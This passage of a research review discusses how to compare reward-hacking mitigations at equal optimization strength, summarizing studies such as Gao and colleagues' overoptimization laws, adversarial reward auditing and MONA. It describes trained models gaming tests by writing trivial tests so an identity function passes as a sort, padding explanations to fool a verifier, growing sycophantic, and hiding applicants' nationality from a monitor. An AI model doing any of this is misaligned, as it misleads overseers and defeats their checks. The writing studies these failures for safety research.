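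The KL penalty affected the gold score as early stopping would, but it raised the proxy reward reached at a given KL divergence. Matching by KL would therefore treat a penalized run and an unpenalized run as equally optimized, even though the penalized run had reached a higher proxy reward.

### Why equal divergence can mean unequal optimization

Gao and colleagues conclude that KL divergence should not be used to compare the amount of optimization between different algorithms. A policy can change in ways that don't affect the reward, which increases the divergence without any optimization. A very small change in the right place can also alter behaviour substantially.

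Suppose a model opens half of its replies with "Certainly" and half with "Of course", and training happens to shift this to 99 per cent and 1 per cent. The shift adds 0.64 nats of KL divergence and makes no difference to honesty. Raising the share of deceptive answers from 1 per cent to 10 per cent adds only 0.14 nats. Two algorithms could therefore have the same total divergence even if one's came mostly from changes in style and the other's almost entirely from learning to please the evaluator.

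Wahi, who compares weight training, selection among samples and search over prompts, gives an example in which the policy further from the reference exploits the proxy less. The reference policy gives three outputs with equal probability, and the proxy overrates the second. One policy is 0.280 nats from the reference, having shifted mostly towards the first output, and gives the overrated output 15 per cent of the time. Another is 0.013 nats from the reference but gives the overrated output 40 per cent of the time.

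A small KL divergence does limit how much the deception rate can change. Wahi uses Pinsker's inequality, a standard result, to limit how much the gap between proxy and true reward can grow. By the same inequality, the deception rate can change by at most √(KL/2). This limit is 10 percentage points at 0.02 nats. It reaches 100 points at 2 nats, so it places no restriction on the film-review model, which was at 6.76 nats.

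Developers often limit prompt search by capping the number of edits or the length of the prompt. Wahi points out that neither limit controls the divergence, since one added line can transform a model's behaviour while a long addition may hardly affect it. To measure prompt search on the same scale as training, experimenters would have to sample answers under the new prompt and compare the probabilities of those answers under the new and old prompts.

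### Later scaling laws

DPO and its relatives have no separate reward model to overoptimize, but Rafailov and colleagues found the same rise and fall in quality. They measured quality by how often GPT-4 preferred a model's summary to a human-written one. The reinforcement learning curve of Gao and colleagues fitted their results well, though a quadratic in d fitted about equally well. In runs with loose KL constraints, quality often peaked only a quarter of the way through the first pass over the data, then declined as the divergence kept growing. Comparing only the final DPO models would miss this peak, so intermediate checkpoints matter even in short runs.

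To compare the KL divergence of a DPO model with that of a model trained by reinforcement learning, experimenters have to generate fresh answers from both. The implicit reward that DPO training reports for the dataset's preferred answers is not a substitute. Those answers often resemble the reference policy's own, in which case their average log ratio approximates the negative of KL(π₀ ‖ π), the divergence in the opposite direction.

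Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, add the amount of preference data to the picture. In their theoretical model, true rewards follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the policy may move K nats, and the proxy learns from M comparisons between answers. The greatest possible gain in true reward is then roughly

σ · √( 2 · min{ K, ln(pM) } )

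where p is the fraction of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The smaller of the two quantities sets the limit. A budget of 2 nats allows a gain of at most 2σ, and doubling that gain takes 8 nats. The data set a limit because M comparisons involve at most 2M answers and give no information about the rest, so the policy can do no better than choose the best relevant answer among those compared. The best of N normal draws improves only with the square root of ln N.

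Aouad and colleagues tested the dependence on data using a gold model with 70 billion parameters, proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion, and 600 to 300,000 comparisons. The highest gold score reached with each amount of data closely followed √(ln M). This formula accounted for 97 to 99 per cent of the variation with noise-free labels and about 95 or 96 per cent with noisy ones. Growth proportional to M or √M fitted far worse, but growth proportional to ln M was much harder to rule out and fitted about as well for the smallest proxy.

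This matters for methods that change how people label data. Suppose a new method uses careful labels that are so expensive that experimenters can afford only a tenth as many. In the formula, the divergence that the data can support falls by ln 10, or 2.3 nats. At equal KL, the new method might be past its peak while the ordinary one is still improving. Experimenters can give both methods the same number of labels or treat the shortage as a drawback of the new method, but they should report which they chose.

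The law from Aouad and colleagues allows for random mistakes in the labels, but not for an evaluator who is systematically fooled. If readers are impressed by invented statistics, collecting more of their comparisons would teach a reward model that preference more precisely. The experiments also trained no policy. Both best-of-n and exponential tilting reweighted the same pool of 8,192 sampled answers per prompt, so their close agreement does not resolve the concern about reinforcement learning. Aouad and colleagues propose testing policy training and human preferences next.

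### Rare answers and other divergences

KL divergence increases only slightly when training makes a very rare answer moderately common. Suppose the reference policy gives a certain answer once in a billion replies and training raises this to once in a hundred. The KL divergence is then about 0.15 nats. If the reward model overrates that answer by 1,000 points, the average proxy reward rises by 10, although the other 99 per cent of replies are as good or bad as before.

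Whether this can happen depends on how often a reward model makes extreme errors. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, distinguish light-tailed errors, which quickly become rare as they get larger, from heavy-tailed ones, which do not. With light-tailed error, loosening the KL penalty lets the optimal policy achieve arbitrarily high true utility. With heavy-tailed error, some policies can obtain arbitrarily high proxy reward while being no more useful than the model they started from. The reward models the paper examined appeared to be light-tailed, so this is mainly a concern about future sources of reward. If the error is heavy-tailed, two runs at the same small divergence could differ greatly in how much they exploited the evaluator.

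*Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes using the χ² (chi-squared) divergence instead, which for a single prompt is Σ π(y)²/π₀(y) − 1. It uses the ratio of probabilities rather than the ratio's logarithm, so the once-in-a-billion answer that added 0.15 nats to the KL divergence would add about 100,000 to the χ² divergence. *Correlated Proxies* applies this divergence to occupancy measures, which record how often a policy reaches each situation and takes each action there. That suits tasks with many steps, where a slight change in one action may lead to an entirely new situation. In several environments built to study reward hacking, penalizing divergence between occupancy measures gave better true reward than penalizing divergence between action probabilities. The χ² version was also less sensitive than KL to the choice of coefficient.

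The χ² penalty guarantees a lower bound on the improvement in true reward. According to *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026), the penalty's strength should be σ·√(1 − r²), where σ is the standard deviation of the proxy reward and r is the correlation between proxy and true reward under the reference policy. A weaker correlation therefore requires the policy to stay closer to the reference policy. However, developers need some ground-truth measure to know r. χ² is also harder to use for matching finished runs, because a few rare answers can dominate it and a sample of ordinary size may miss them. KL divergence is much easier to estimate, partly because it gives those answers little weight.

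### Comparisons within and between algorithms

Equal KL divergence is most informative when the two methods share an algorithm and differ only in the reward or the labels, for example when experimenters run the same reinforcement learning with and without a lie detector to assist the labellers. A similar share of each run's divergence then probably comes from changes that don't affect the score, particularly if the two runs produce answers of similar length. Gao and colleagues found regular trends with divergence within each algorithm, and their policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters reached their highest gold scores at almost the same KL. A difference in deception at equal divergence is then good evidence about which direction each reward pushes the policy.

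Comparing two algorithms at equal KL divergence can still support a conclusion if experimenters know which one uses divergence less efficiently. PPO uses more divergence than best-of-n for the same amount of optimization, so at equal KL it has probably optimized less. If deception rises with optimization strength, matching by KL favours PPO. A PPO model that deceived more than a best-of-n model at the same divergence would therefore be strong evidence against PPO, but one that deceived less might have done so only because it was optimized less. If experimenters don't know which algorithm uses more of its divergence on irrelevant changes, they can't tell which one the comparison favours.

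## Matching by proxy reward

Proxy reward is the most direct of the three measures of optimization strength, because it is what training or selection raises. Style changes such as the shift from "Of course" to "Certainly" gain no proxy reward, so they don't affect the match. Measuring proxy reward also takes little extra work, because experimenters already have the evaluator and only need to score fresh answers from each policy on the same prompts. They can then interpolate between checkpoints, as with KL divergence.

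### Reinforcement learning and best-of-n at equal reward

Gao and colleagues plotted the gold score against the proxy score for reinforcement learning and for best-of-n. The two algorithms looked much more alike than when plotted against KL divergence. But early on, reinforcement learning needed a larger rise in proxy reward to reach the same gold score as best-of-n, and later its gold score peaked higher. At equal proxy reward, best-of-n would therefore look better when policies are weakly optimized, while reinforcement learning could look better when they are strongly optimized.

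Policies with the same average proxy reward can also give different mixtures of answers. In the three-answer example with the easily fooled evaluator, best-of-ten has an average proxy reward of 1.65 and deceives 65 per cent of the time. The tilted policy with the same average deceives 70 per cent of the time. Its extra deceptive answers offset its poor answers, which score 0 and make up 6 per cent of the total, compared with less than 1 per cent for best-of-ten. The gap of 5 percentage points in deception is somewhat smaller than the 7 points at equal KL divergence.

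Matching by proxy reward and matching by KL divergence give different results for the KL penalty. In Gao and colleagues' runs, the penalty raised the proxy score at a given divergence but not the gold score, so at equal proxy reward a penalized policy has a lower divergence than an unpenalized one. Matched by proxy reward, the penalty would therefore appear to lower the gold score before the gold score peaks and to raise it afterward. Matched by KL, it shows no effect on the gold score.

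### How much of a gain is real

In the simplest model of an imperfect evaluator, an answer's proxy score is its true score X plus independent noise Z. Gao and colleagues derive the average true score of answers with a given proxy score x̂:

E[X | x̂] = E[X] + (x̂ − E[X] − E[Z]) · Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z))

The formula is exact if X and Z are both normally distributed, and approximately right if X is normal and Z stays within a narrow range. The fraction at the end is the share of the gain that is real. Suppose true scores and noise each have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. The share is then one half, so answers with a proxy score of 2 have an average true score of 1, and answers with a proxy score of 4 have an average true score of 2. If the variance of the noise is 3 instead, only a quarter of the gain is real. Two methods with equal gains in proxy reward may therefore have very different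 gains in true score.

This model can't produce a gold score that rises and then falls. The share is a positive constant, so the true score rises linearly with the proxy score, however noisy the evaluator is. Gao and colleagues did see gold scores fall, and they think the main cause was that the policy reached answers unlike those in the reward model's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in that data, the reward model may keep rewarding length after extra length has stopped helping.

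Other research relaxes the assumptions about the error. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that the frequency of very large errors determines whether over-optimizing a measure is useless or actively harmful for the true goal. This frequency also matters for the KL penalty. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) also drops the assumption that the error is independent of the goal. In its example with a heavy-tailed error that depends on the goal, the expected value of the goal falls to zero.

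Independence is an unrealistic assumption for evaluator deception, because an invented statistic makes an answer worse while raising its score. If X and Z are normal but correlated, the share becomes (Var(X) + Cov(X, Z)) / (Var(X) + Var(Z) + 2·Cov(X, Z)). With variances of 1 and 4 and a covariance of −1.5, the share is −1/4, so each point of proxy reward gained comes with a loss of a quarter point of true quality. The relation is still linear, so quality falls from the start. Quality can rise first and fall later only if the relation between proxy reward and true quality changes during training, for instance because honest improvements run out before deceptive ones.

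### When each method has its own score

Many methods for reducing deception change the reward, so the runs being compared no longer share a proxy reward. Bradley–Terry scores from different reward models can't be compared directly, because their zero point is arbitrary and their scale depends on the labels.

A higher score under one evaluator can come with much worse work than a lower score under another, even when the rewards are on the same scale. Wahi gives a small numerical example in which the starting policy has a true reward of 0.31. One proxy overrates bad outputs that are initially rare, and a restricted optimizer that stands in for prompt search reaches a proxy reward of 0.79 and a true reward of 0.60. A second proxy overrates an output that is already common, and the same kind of optimizer reaches a proxy reward of 0.87 but a true reward of 0.04.

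A new reward may also change how far the policy moves. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) compares ordinary reward models with ones hardened against adversarial text. At the same penalty coefficients, policies trained with the hardened models tended to have a lower KL divergence per token. The paper interprets this as a sign of reduced reward hacking, though weaker optimization would also lower the divergence. A language model acting as judge preferred these policies' answers, so they were not simply undertrained. However, a run with an ordinary reward model, stopped at the same divergence, might also have done well with the judge.

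*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) compares policies trained with many different judges. Each judge was a language model that wrote a verdict on which of two short stories was better, either immediately or after some reasoning. The policy kept writing new pairs of stories, and DPO updated it using the judge's verdicts. The paper converts these verdicts into Elo ratings, the kind used to rank chess players, but fits them separately for each judge, so a rating of 1,800 from one judge can't be compared with 1,800 from another. To compare the policies, it uses a single gold evaluator, a 32-billion-parameter model trained on Reddit votes, to rate all of them.

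In one run, a 4-billion-parameter judge that reasoned before answering trained a policy of the same size. Between steps 320 and 460, the policy's rating from its own judge rose from 1808 to 1972, while its gold rating fell from 803 to 502. Ratings can be compared only within each set. By the Elo formula, the policy's own judge would pick the later version's stories over the earlier version's about 72 per cent of the time, while the gold evaluator would pick them only about 15 per cent of the time.

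Gold ratings could also change a lot between neighbouring checkpoints. At step 450, this policy led another one, trained by a judge without special preparation, by 577 to 414. Ten steps later, it trailed by 502 to 542. A comparison that matches only one checkpoint from each run could therefore favour either policy.

Judges that reasoned were more accurate on a fixed set of human-written stories, but judges that answered at once trained policies with a higher peak rating from the common gold evaluator in seven of eight matched settings. The judges' own scores could not have shown this difference. However, the gold evaluator also answers at once and belongs to the same model family as the non-reasoning judges, so it may share their preferences. When Raychev and colleagues asked a different model to compare the best stories in two of the settings, it chose those from the policies trained with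 non-reasoning judges in 42 of 80 cases, which is too close to half to show which policies were better. In one of these settings, 94 per cent of the highly rated stories opened with the same line.

### Putting policies on one scale

Experimenters can score every policy with one fixed evaluator, express each method's gain relative to the reference policy's average and spread, or match on ground-truth task success. These choices can lead to very different comparisons.

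Suppose a new method adds a detector to the easily fooled evaluator in the three-answer example, which lowers the deceptive answer's score from 2 to 0.5. At β = 2, the new policy gives the good honest answer 72 per cent of the time and the deceptive one 8.8 per cent. The table shows where the ordinary run would have to stop to match it.

| What the comparison holds equal | New method's value | Ordinary run's β at that value | Ordinary method deceives |
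|---|---|---|---|
| Each method's own average score | 0.76 | 0.50 | 20.0% |
| Average score from the ordinary evaluator | 0.89 | 0.72 | 25.9% |
| Own gain, in standard deviations of the reference policy's scores | 0.91 | 1.08 | 36.9% |
| Average score from the new evaluator | 0.76 | None (highest value 0.60) | No match |
| Share of good honest answers | 72% | None (highest value 38%) | No match |

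The new method is better in every row that has a match, but its advantage ranges from 11 to 28 percentage points. The first row is worthless as a comparison because adding 1 to every score from the new evaluator would not affect training, but to match the new scores, the ordinary run would have to continue until it deceived 79 per cent of the time.

Scoring both policies with the same evaluator solves this problem, but the choice of evaluator matters. The ordinary run trains directly against the ordinary evaluator and gains some of its score by deception. It therefore reaches the new policy's score early, at β = 0.72, when it does not yet deceive very often, so matching on this evaluator favours the ordinary method. The new evaluator has the opposite bias, and the ordinary run never reaches the required score on it. An outside evaluator has no built-in bias towards either method but may share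 one method's blind spots, as the gold evaluator of Raychev and colleagues perhaps did. The evaluator used for matching should not also be used to measure deception, since matching would then remove part of the difference that the experiment is meant to find.

*Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) used three reward models to select among up to 405 answers to each prompt, with the same number of draws for each model. The plain Bradley–Terry reward model gave its selections the highest normalized scores of the three, but a common gold model ranked those selections lowest. Matching by the number of draws was sounder here than matching by the reward models' own scores, which would have made the weakest selector seem the most successful.

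Normalization removes arbitrary constants. Gao and colleagues shifted every reward model so that the initial policy's average score was zero, and Aouad and colleagues also divided each proxy's gain by that proxy's standard deviation. But in the example, the detector has lowered the highest scores, which reduces the standard deviation from 0.67 to 0.45. Dividing by the smaller number makes the new method's gain look larger, so the ordinary run has to train for longer to match it, which favours the new method. With some rewards, large standardized gains are impossible. If half of the reference policy's programs pass a test and the reward is 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, even a perfect policy gains only one standard deviation.

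Two sets of scores with the same mean and spread can also have different shapes. Aouad and colleagues found that their gold scores were not normally distributed, particularly at the extremes, so a gain of three standard deviations need not be equally rare under two evaluators. Ranks avoid this problem. *Whether or Where?* (2026) proposes an audit of best-of-n that relates an answer's true quality to its rank within a pool of candidates, so rescaling the scores without changing their order does not affect the result. The audit requires answers with known outcomes.

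Matching on task success shows how often each method deceives when it does equally useful work, which is probably what developers care about most. However, it needs ground truth, and more than one checkpoint can match. In the example, the ordinary policy gives the good honest answer 30 per cent of the time both before training and at β = 1.79, but it deceives 10 per cent of the time at the first point and 60 per cent at the second. A mediocre new method would look worse than the ordinary one if matched to the first point and better if matched to the second. Experimenters could avoid this ambiguity by recording other measures during training. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) measures the KL divergence every 50 steps, along with how often the proxy and a common gold model agree about the policy's current answers.

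### Auditing the reward

*Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector much like the one in the example. One model, the hacker, searches for answers that earn a high score from a fixed reward model without deserving it. A classifier, the auditor, learns to recognize such answers from the reward model's internal activations. In a second stage, PPO trains a fresh policy on the original reward multiplied by a power of the auditor's estimated probability that the answer is genuine. Among high-scoring answers, genuine ones keep about 80 per cent of their reward and exploits keep 5 to 7 per cent.

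The results for a Llama model with 8 billion parameters include both sycophancy, which here means giving up a correct answer when the user disagrees, and helpfulness:

| Policy | Sycophancy | Helpfulness | Win rate against the starting model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 34.1% | 44.8 | – |
| PPO | 67.6% | 79.2 | 62.3% |
| PPO with a KL penalty | 53.8% | 70.1 | 62.8% |
| Audited reward | 36.4% | 78.6 | 71.8% |

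All of these runs began from the same starting model and were scored by win rate, with GPT-4o as the judge, but they have no common measure of optimization strength. Beigi and colleagues report the penalty coefficient for the audited run, 0.05, but not the KL divergence that any policy reached. They observe that proxy reward rose more slowly under auditing once the ordinary run began to exploit the reward model, so the audited policy may have been optimized less by the end of training.

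Weak optimization is still a poor explanation for the whole difference, because the audited policy is almost as helpful as the PPO policy. If the KL penalty acts like early stopping, as it did for Gao and colleagues, the two PPO runs give a rough curve of sycophancy against helpfulness for the ordinary method. Interpolating between them gives about 67 per cent sycophancy at a helpfulness of 78.6, some 30 points above the audited policy.

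A curve based on two runs could easily be wrong. Beigi and colleagues report that, in the sycophancy task, proxy reward and true performance moved together for a long time at the start of ordinary training before separating. A checkpoint from just before the separation might have been nearly as helpful as the final PPO policy and much less sycophantic, but the results table doesn't include one. Part of the improvement may also come from information that was available to the auditor but not to ordinary PPO, since the researchers checked the auditor's examples of genuine answers against ground-truth measures.

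Strengthening the auditing by raising the exponent on the auditor's estimate at first reduced hacking and improved performance. Beyond a certain point, it continued to reduce hacking but also began to suppress good answers. Only the first effect is clear evidence of a better reward, because stopping an ordinary run early could produce the second.

### A reward with a constant average

*Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy, 2026) replaces the reward model with the Bayesian truth serum, a scoring rule for surveys in which nobody knows the correct answers. The model being trained gives 64 responses to a true-or-false question that comes with a user's opinion. Each response contains an answer and a prediction of how many respondents will say "true". A response scores higher if its answer is more common than the group predicted, and also if its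 own prediction is accurate.

Suppose that 48 of the 64 responses say "true" and that every response predicted 60 per cent. Each "true" response earns ln(0.75/0.60), or 0.22, and each "false" response earns ln(0.25/0.40), or −0.47. Every response also loses 0.05 because the prediction was wrong. The totals are 0.17 and −0.52, and their average over the 64 responses is zero. With the weights the researchers use, the scores in a group always sum to zero. Apart from penalties for unreadable responses, the policy's average reward is therefore the same before and after training, so experimenters cannot use it to match runs.

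Mytsyk and colleagues compared their truth serum method with three published methods and with a GRPO run that rewarded correct answers. They used the same 3-billion-parameter starting model, questions and rule for choosing a checkpoint throughout. All four alternatives used the correct answers in training. They measured how often an answer changed when the user's opinion was added. With the truth serum, this rate fell from 23 to 4 per cent, while accuracy rose from 80 to 93 per cent with the opinion present and fell by 2 points without it. The run that rewarded correctness finished at a rate of 5 per cent, and supervised training on synthetic examples finished at 1 per cent. With 100 test questions and one training run per method, the differences between these final rates are too small to rank the methods.

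Weaker optimization can't explain the fall from 23 per cent, because the comparison is with the untrained model, which had no optimization. The experiment shows that this reward can remove existing sycophancy in this model, but the changes in Llama, Qwen and Gemma models on the same test were small. It doesn't show how the reward would compare with ordinary RLHF at equal strength, because none of the runs optimized for the approval of an evaluator that could be fooled.

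Counting changed answers alone can mislead, as one variant shows. When the researchers rewarded only surprisingly common answers and ignored the predictions, the policy ended up giving the same answer to nearly every question. Under the prompt used in training, its rate of changed answers fell by 24 points, more than with the full reward, but its accuracy when shown the user's opinion fell by 25 points.

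The main results include compute but no KL divergence for any of the methods. The truth serum used about 80 times as much compute as supervised training on synthetic examples.

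## Matching by compute, and the case of myopic training

Developers can set the amount of compute before training starts, but they learn a run's KL divergence and proxy reward only by measuring them. Compute is therefore the easiest of the three to match, and experimenters often just give both methods the same number of training steps. This shows what each method achieves with a fixed amount of compute, but the two may not have optimized equally hard, because a run can use all its compute while hardly changing the model.

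### What a budget counts

At least four quantities are called "compute." The simplest is the number of gradient steps, or updates to the model's parameters. Comparing methods at equal steps shows which learns faster, if the learning rate and the number of answers per update are also equal. In reinforcement learning software, however, "step" often means one action in the environment, and a single update may use hundreds of those.

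The number of sampled answers limits what a policy can discover. If one answer in 1,000 fools the evaluator, 600 samples have a 45 per cent chance of including at least one, and 1,200 have a 70 per cent chance. Two runs with the same number of gradient steps can differ by this much if one draws four answers per prompt and the other draws eight.

Counting floating-point operations, the elementary calculations that hardware performs, shows how much computation a hardware budget buys and puts training and best-of-n on one scale. By a common rule of thumb, generating a token takes about two operations per model parameter, and training on it takes about six more. Sampling an answer and training on it therefore takes about as much compute as generating four answers, so a run that trains on 1,200 answers uses about as much as generating 4,800. Best-of-16 needs no training, but it generates 15 extra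 answers for every question, so it reaches the same total after 320 questions. Which method uses less compute depends on how many questions users ask, but that number doesn't affect how strongly either method optimizes its answer to any one question.

Finally, experimenters can count expensive human labels, to find out how much each method achieves with a given amount of human attention. For some methods, human attention is the resource that matters. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that an overseer could base approval on a prediction market or an entire research project. A comparison at equal gradient steps would ignore the work that goes into such a judgement.

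### Equal steps with unequal effects

*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) shows that the number of training steps may be a poor measure of optimization. In its experiment, a list of access rules allows or blocks an AI agent's request to use a tool, depending on ten features such as the user's role and the target domain. A model with 4 billion parameters sees the rules, the request and the decision, and writes a few sentences explaining the decision. The features have only 124,416 possible combinations, so a program can check them all and find exactly which features determined the outcome. The true reward is high when an explanation cites those features and few others. The researchers computed this reward for every answer in every run, but used it for training only in the control runs.

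All runs began from the same model and lasted 150 steps, with eight sampled answers per step. Only the evaluator differed. An outcome-only evaluator checked whether the explanation named the right decision and ignored the reasons. A sufficiency evaluator checked whether the cited features were enough to settle the decision, but did not penalize irrelevant ones. Where the table gives two values, they come from two random seeds.

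| Evaluator used in training | Steps that updated the model | Final true reward (0.731 at the start) |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | 139 and 126 | 0.838 and 0.905 |
| Outcome-only | 13 | 0.714 |
| Sufficiency | 82 and 99 | 0.667 and 0.639 |

Nearly every explanation named the right decision, so the outcome-only evaluator usually gave all eight answers full marks. The training algorithm, like GRPO, learns only from differences between those answers' scores, so it skipped 137 of the 150 steps. True reward ended 0.017 below its starting value, a change smaller than the standard error of the final measurement.

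The sufficiency evaluator kept supplying a signal, and the model learned to pad its explanations. In the two runs, the average number of cited features rose from 6.0 to 7.5 and from 5.1 to 8.6. One late explanation cited eight features, five of them irrelevant. It scored 1.00 with the evaluator, but its true score was 0.55. On held-out rules, the first run's true reward fell from 0.731 to 0.667, while its final proxy score was 0.940. This counts as evaluator deception because padding led the evaluator to rate a poor explanation as excellent.

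After 150 steps, training with the outcome-only evaluator had lost less true reward than training with the sufficiency evaluator. This doesn't establish that the outcome-only evaluator is safer, because 13 updates give little evidence of what would happen if training kept optimizing a reward.

The choice of baseline can also hide the difference. Arunkumar and colleagues define damage as the shortfall from the exact-reward controls, which averaged 0.871. By this definition, the outcome-only run did 0.16 of damage and the first sufficiency run did 0.20, which seem similar. But an untrained model would already have a shortfall of 0.14, so only about 0.02 of the outcome-only damage and 0.06 of the sufficiency damage is a decline from the untrained model's score.

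Counting only the steps that updated the model, or effective steps, may not be enough to match runs. Arunkumar and colleagues tried a similar adjustment when they predicted damage from the evaluator's selection error, the probability that it prefers the worse of two explanations. Multiplying this error by the share of effective steps improved the fit (R²) from 0.77 to 0.94 among the six runs whose evaluators tended to overrate answers. But the formula predicted only about half of the outcome-only run's damage, and its coefficients did not carry over when the researchers repeated the experiment with different software and hardware. In that replication, one outcome-only run ended 0.094 below its control, as far as the sufficiency run beside it, although the outcome-only run's proxy score stayed near the maximum throughout. Since a run with few effective steps may still drift, experimenters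 have to measure where it ended up.

The size of each update matters too. An earlier version of the experiment also ran for 150 steps, but with twice the learning rate, half as many answers per step and no cap on the size of an update. With an evaluator that made random mistakes, true reward fell to 0.083, compared with 0.678 in the later version. The lower figure comes from only eight test cases, but sampling error is very unlikely to explain so large a gap.

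Elapsed time is no better as a measure of optimization strength. A run that used an outside language model as its evaluator took 16.2 hours, compared with about 75 minutes for the usual run, because training had to wait for the model's replies. The run's final true reward was 0.865, close to the average of the controls.

### How MONA changes the objective

Myopic optimization with non-myopic approval, or MONA, is a hard case for any measure of strength because it deliberately gives up part of the optimization that ordinary training performs. Ordinary reinforcement learning chooses the action aᵢ in situation sᵢ to maximize

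r(sᵢ, aᵢ) + E[ Σ γ^(j−i) · r(sⱼ, aⱼ) ]

where r is the reward, the sum runs over all later steps j, and γ is a factor that may discount later rewards. MONA replaces the expected sum with an overseer's judgement of how useful the action will be:

r_I(sᵢ, aᵢ) + r_A(sᵢ, aᵢ)

Here r_I is the immediate reward and r_A is the approval. The policy may still pursue long plans, but only because the overseer approves of their individual steps.

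Farquhar and colleagues call a reward hack multi-step when the high return requires at least two of its steps together. The first step then increases the return only through the later ones. Suppose a model writes tests for a program and then writes the program. The tests earn a reward of 0.1 whether they are thorough or trivial, but the program earns 0.7 if they are thorough and 1.0 if they are trivial. Ordinary training credits the test-writing step with the total, which is 0.8 for thorough tests and 1.1 for trivial ones, so it reinforces trivial tests. MONA credits the step with 0.1 either way, which removes the advantage of trivial tests.

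Farquhar and colleagues prove a general version of this using causal diagrams. When a MONA agent acts, it has an incentive to influence the current situation, the immediate reward and the approval, but no later situation or reward. An ordinary agent has an incentive to influence all of them. The MONA agent can therefore still gain by making a single action look better to the overseer than it is. It may also take the first step of a longer hack by accident, since the theorem concerns incentives and does not rule out any behaviour.

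The short horizon protects against reward hacking only if the overseer's idea of a good action differs from whatever earns the most reward later. By another of the paper's theorems, MONA produces an optimal policy if approval equals the future reward that an optimal policy would obtain. When the reward is flawed, an "optimal" policy may be one that hacks it, and a myopic agent trained on this kind of approval would learn the hack.

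### Lower reward and better programs

Two of the paper's three test environments use Gemini 1.5 Flash and have two steps per episode. In the coding environment, the model first writes ten tests and then a program. Another language model scores the tests for validity and correctness but not for how much of the problem they cover. The program's score is mainly the share of those ten tests it passes. A separate set of high-quality tests provides the ground-truth measure.

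MONA and ordinary training received the same supervision, with one score after the first step and another after the second. The only difference was that ordinary training also credited the first step with the second score. This rules out more or better labels as the reason MONA did better.

Ordinary training eventually produced tests that specified almost nothing about the problem. When asked to sort a list, the model wrote the same test ten times, with an already sorted list, and then wrote a program that returned its input unchanged. The model trained with MONA wrote a program that sorted the list. Over ten random seeds, MONA earned a lower return from the training rewards, but its programs passed more of the held-out tests.

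Farquhar and colleagues point out that MONA's lower return is expected, because ordinary training maximizes the total return and MONA does not. The lower return is therefore not evidence of honesty, and it would appear even if MONA had learned nothing useful. Matching runs by return would also bias the comparison, because an ordinary run would have to stop early to match MONA's return, perhaps before it had learned to hack.

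Held-out tests can help show whether MONA is just a weaker version of ordinary training. If it were, its policy should resemble an early checkpoint of the ordinary run, with about the same true success. Transcripts from the two runs suggest otherwise. After 300 to 400 updates, both models had begun to write better programs, but the ordinary one already tended to write narrower tests. By about 500 updates, the ordinary model was hacking strongly, while MONA's model made markedly fewer mistakes than before and kept improving. MONA thus continued to gain real skill past the point where an ordinary run would have had to stop. A full check would compare MONA with the ordinary checkpoint that had the highest held-out score, since beating an ordinary policy that has already collapsed is easy.

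The coding result also depends on an unusual starting point. Because the model was already good at such problems, the researchers instructed it to act as a bad programmer so that training could improve its performance. They believe this subtly affected exploration and learning.

In the loan environment, the model summarizes an application, leaving out the applicant's nationality, and then accepts or rejects the application from its summary alone. A monitor penalizes mentions of nationality. In the constructed data, nationality always predicts the correct label, and the applicant's finances predict it 70 per cent of the time. With +1 for a correct decision and −1 for a wrong one, a model that ignores nationality can average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

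Ordinary training exceeded this limit while almost never triggering the monitor. The model had learned to convey nationality indirectly, in a form the monitor missed. Changing only the stated nationality sharply reduced its performance, which confirmed that nationality was driving the decisions. The model trained with MONA roughly reached the honest limit, and the same change did not affect its performance. Too little optimization is unlikely to explain this result, because a model that ignores nationality could hardly have performed any better.

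Such comparisons are informative only if ordinary training produces hacking. In another environment, two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions, and Farquhar and colleagues expected ordinary training to teach them to collude. The agents tried colluding but settled on competitive bidding, as they did under MONA. The researchers attribute this to the learning setup, which was more complicated than in the other environments. The equal outcomes are therefore weak evidence about MONA, because the ordinary run may not have optimized well enough to find the hack.

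### Varying the horizon

The third environment, Camera Dropbox, is a small grid on which an agent is meant to push one of two blocks into a hole. A camera watches the hole and ends the episode when a block goes in. If the agent first blocks the camera's view, it can push in both blocks and collect the reward twice. Each episode lasts at most 50 moves, and every move reduces the reward by 0.01.

This environment is simple enough for value iteration, an algorithm that computes the best actions by working backwards in time. After M rounds the agent takes M steps of reward into account, so the researchers could vary the horizon without noise from training. The approval came from the value function of a policy that behaved as intended, sometimes with random noise added.

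As the horizon grew, behaviour passed through up to three regions: failure to complete the task, the intended behaviour, and hacking. With accurate approval, an agent with a horizon of one step already behaved as intended, and longer horizons led to hacking. Noisier approval widened the region of failure, so the agent needed a longer horizon to perform well. Even with considerable noise, some horizon gave good performance without hacking. When it took two or three blocks to obstruct the camera, longer horizons were safe as well.

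Hacking is rare in the first two regions, so the hacking rate alone cannot distinguish an agent that behaves well from one that can't do the task.

An additional experiment without approval serves as the early-stopped baseline for this environment, because running value iteration for M rounds with no approval is the same as stopping ordinary value iteration after M rounds. Agents without approval needed a longer horizon to complete the task at all, whereas one step was enough with accurate approval. MONA therefore does have an advantage over early stopping here, but it uses extra information. The approval was computed from a policy that already encoded the intended behaviour, and the early-stopped agent had no access to that information. With very noisy approval, MONA was worse at avoiding hacking than it was with no approval.

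Changing the horizon changes what training optimizes, not only how hard it optimizes, so the horizon is not a scale of optimization strength. A longer horizon usually yields more reward, but Farquhar and colleagues construct a three-step problem in which an agent that looks one step ahead earns 91 and an agent that looks two steps ahead earns −91.

### Two checks against weak optimization

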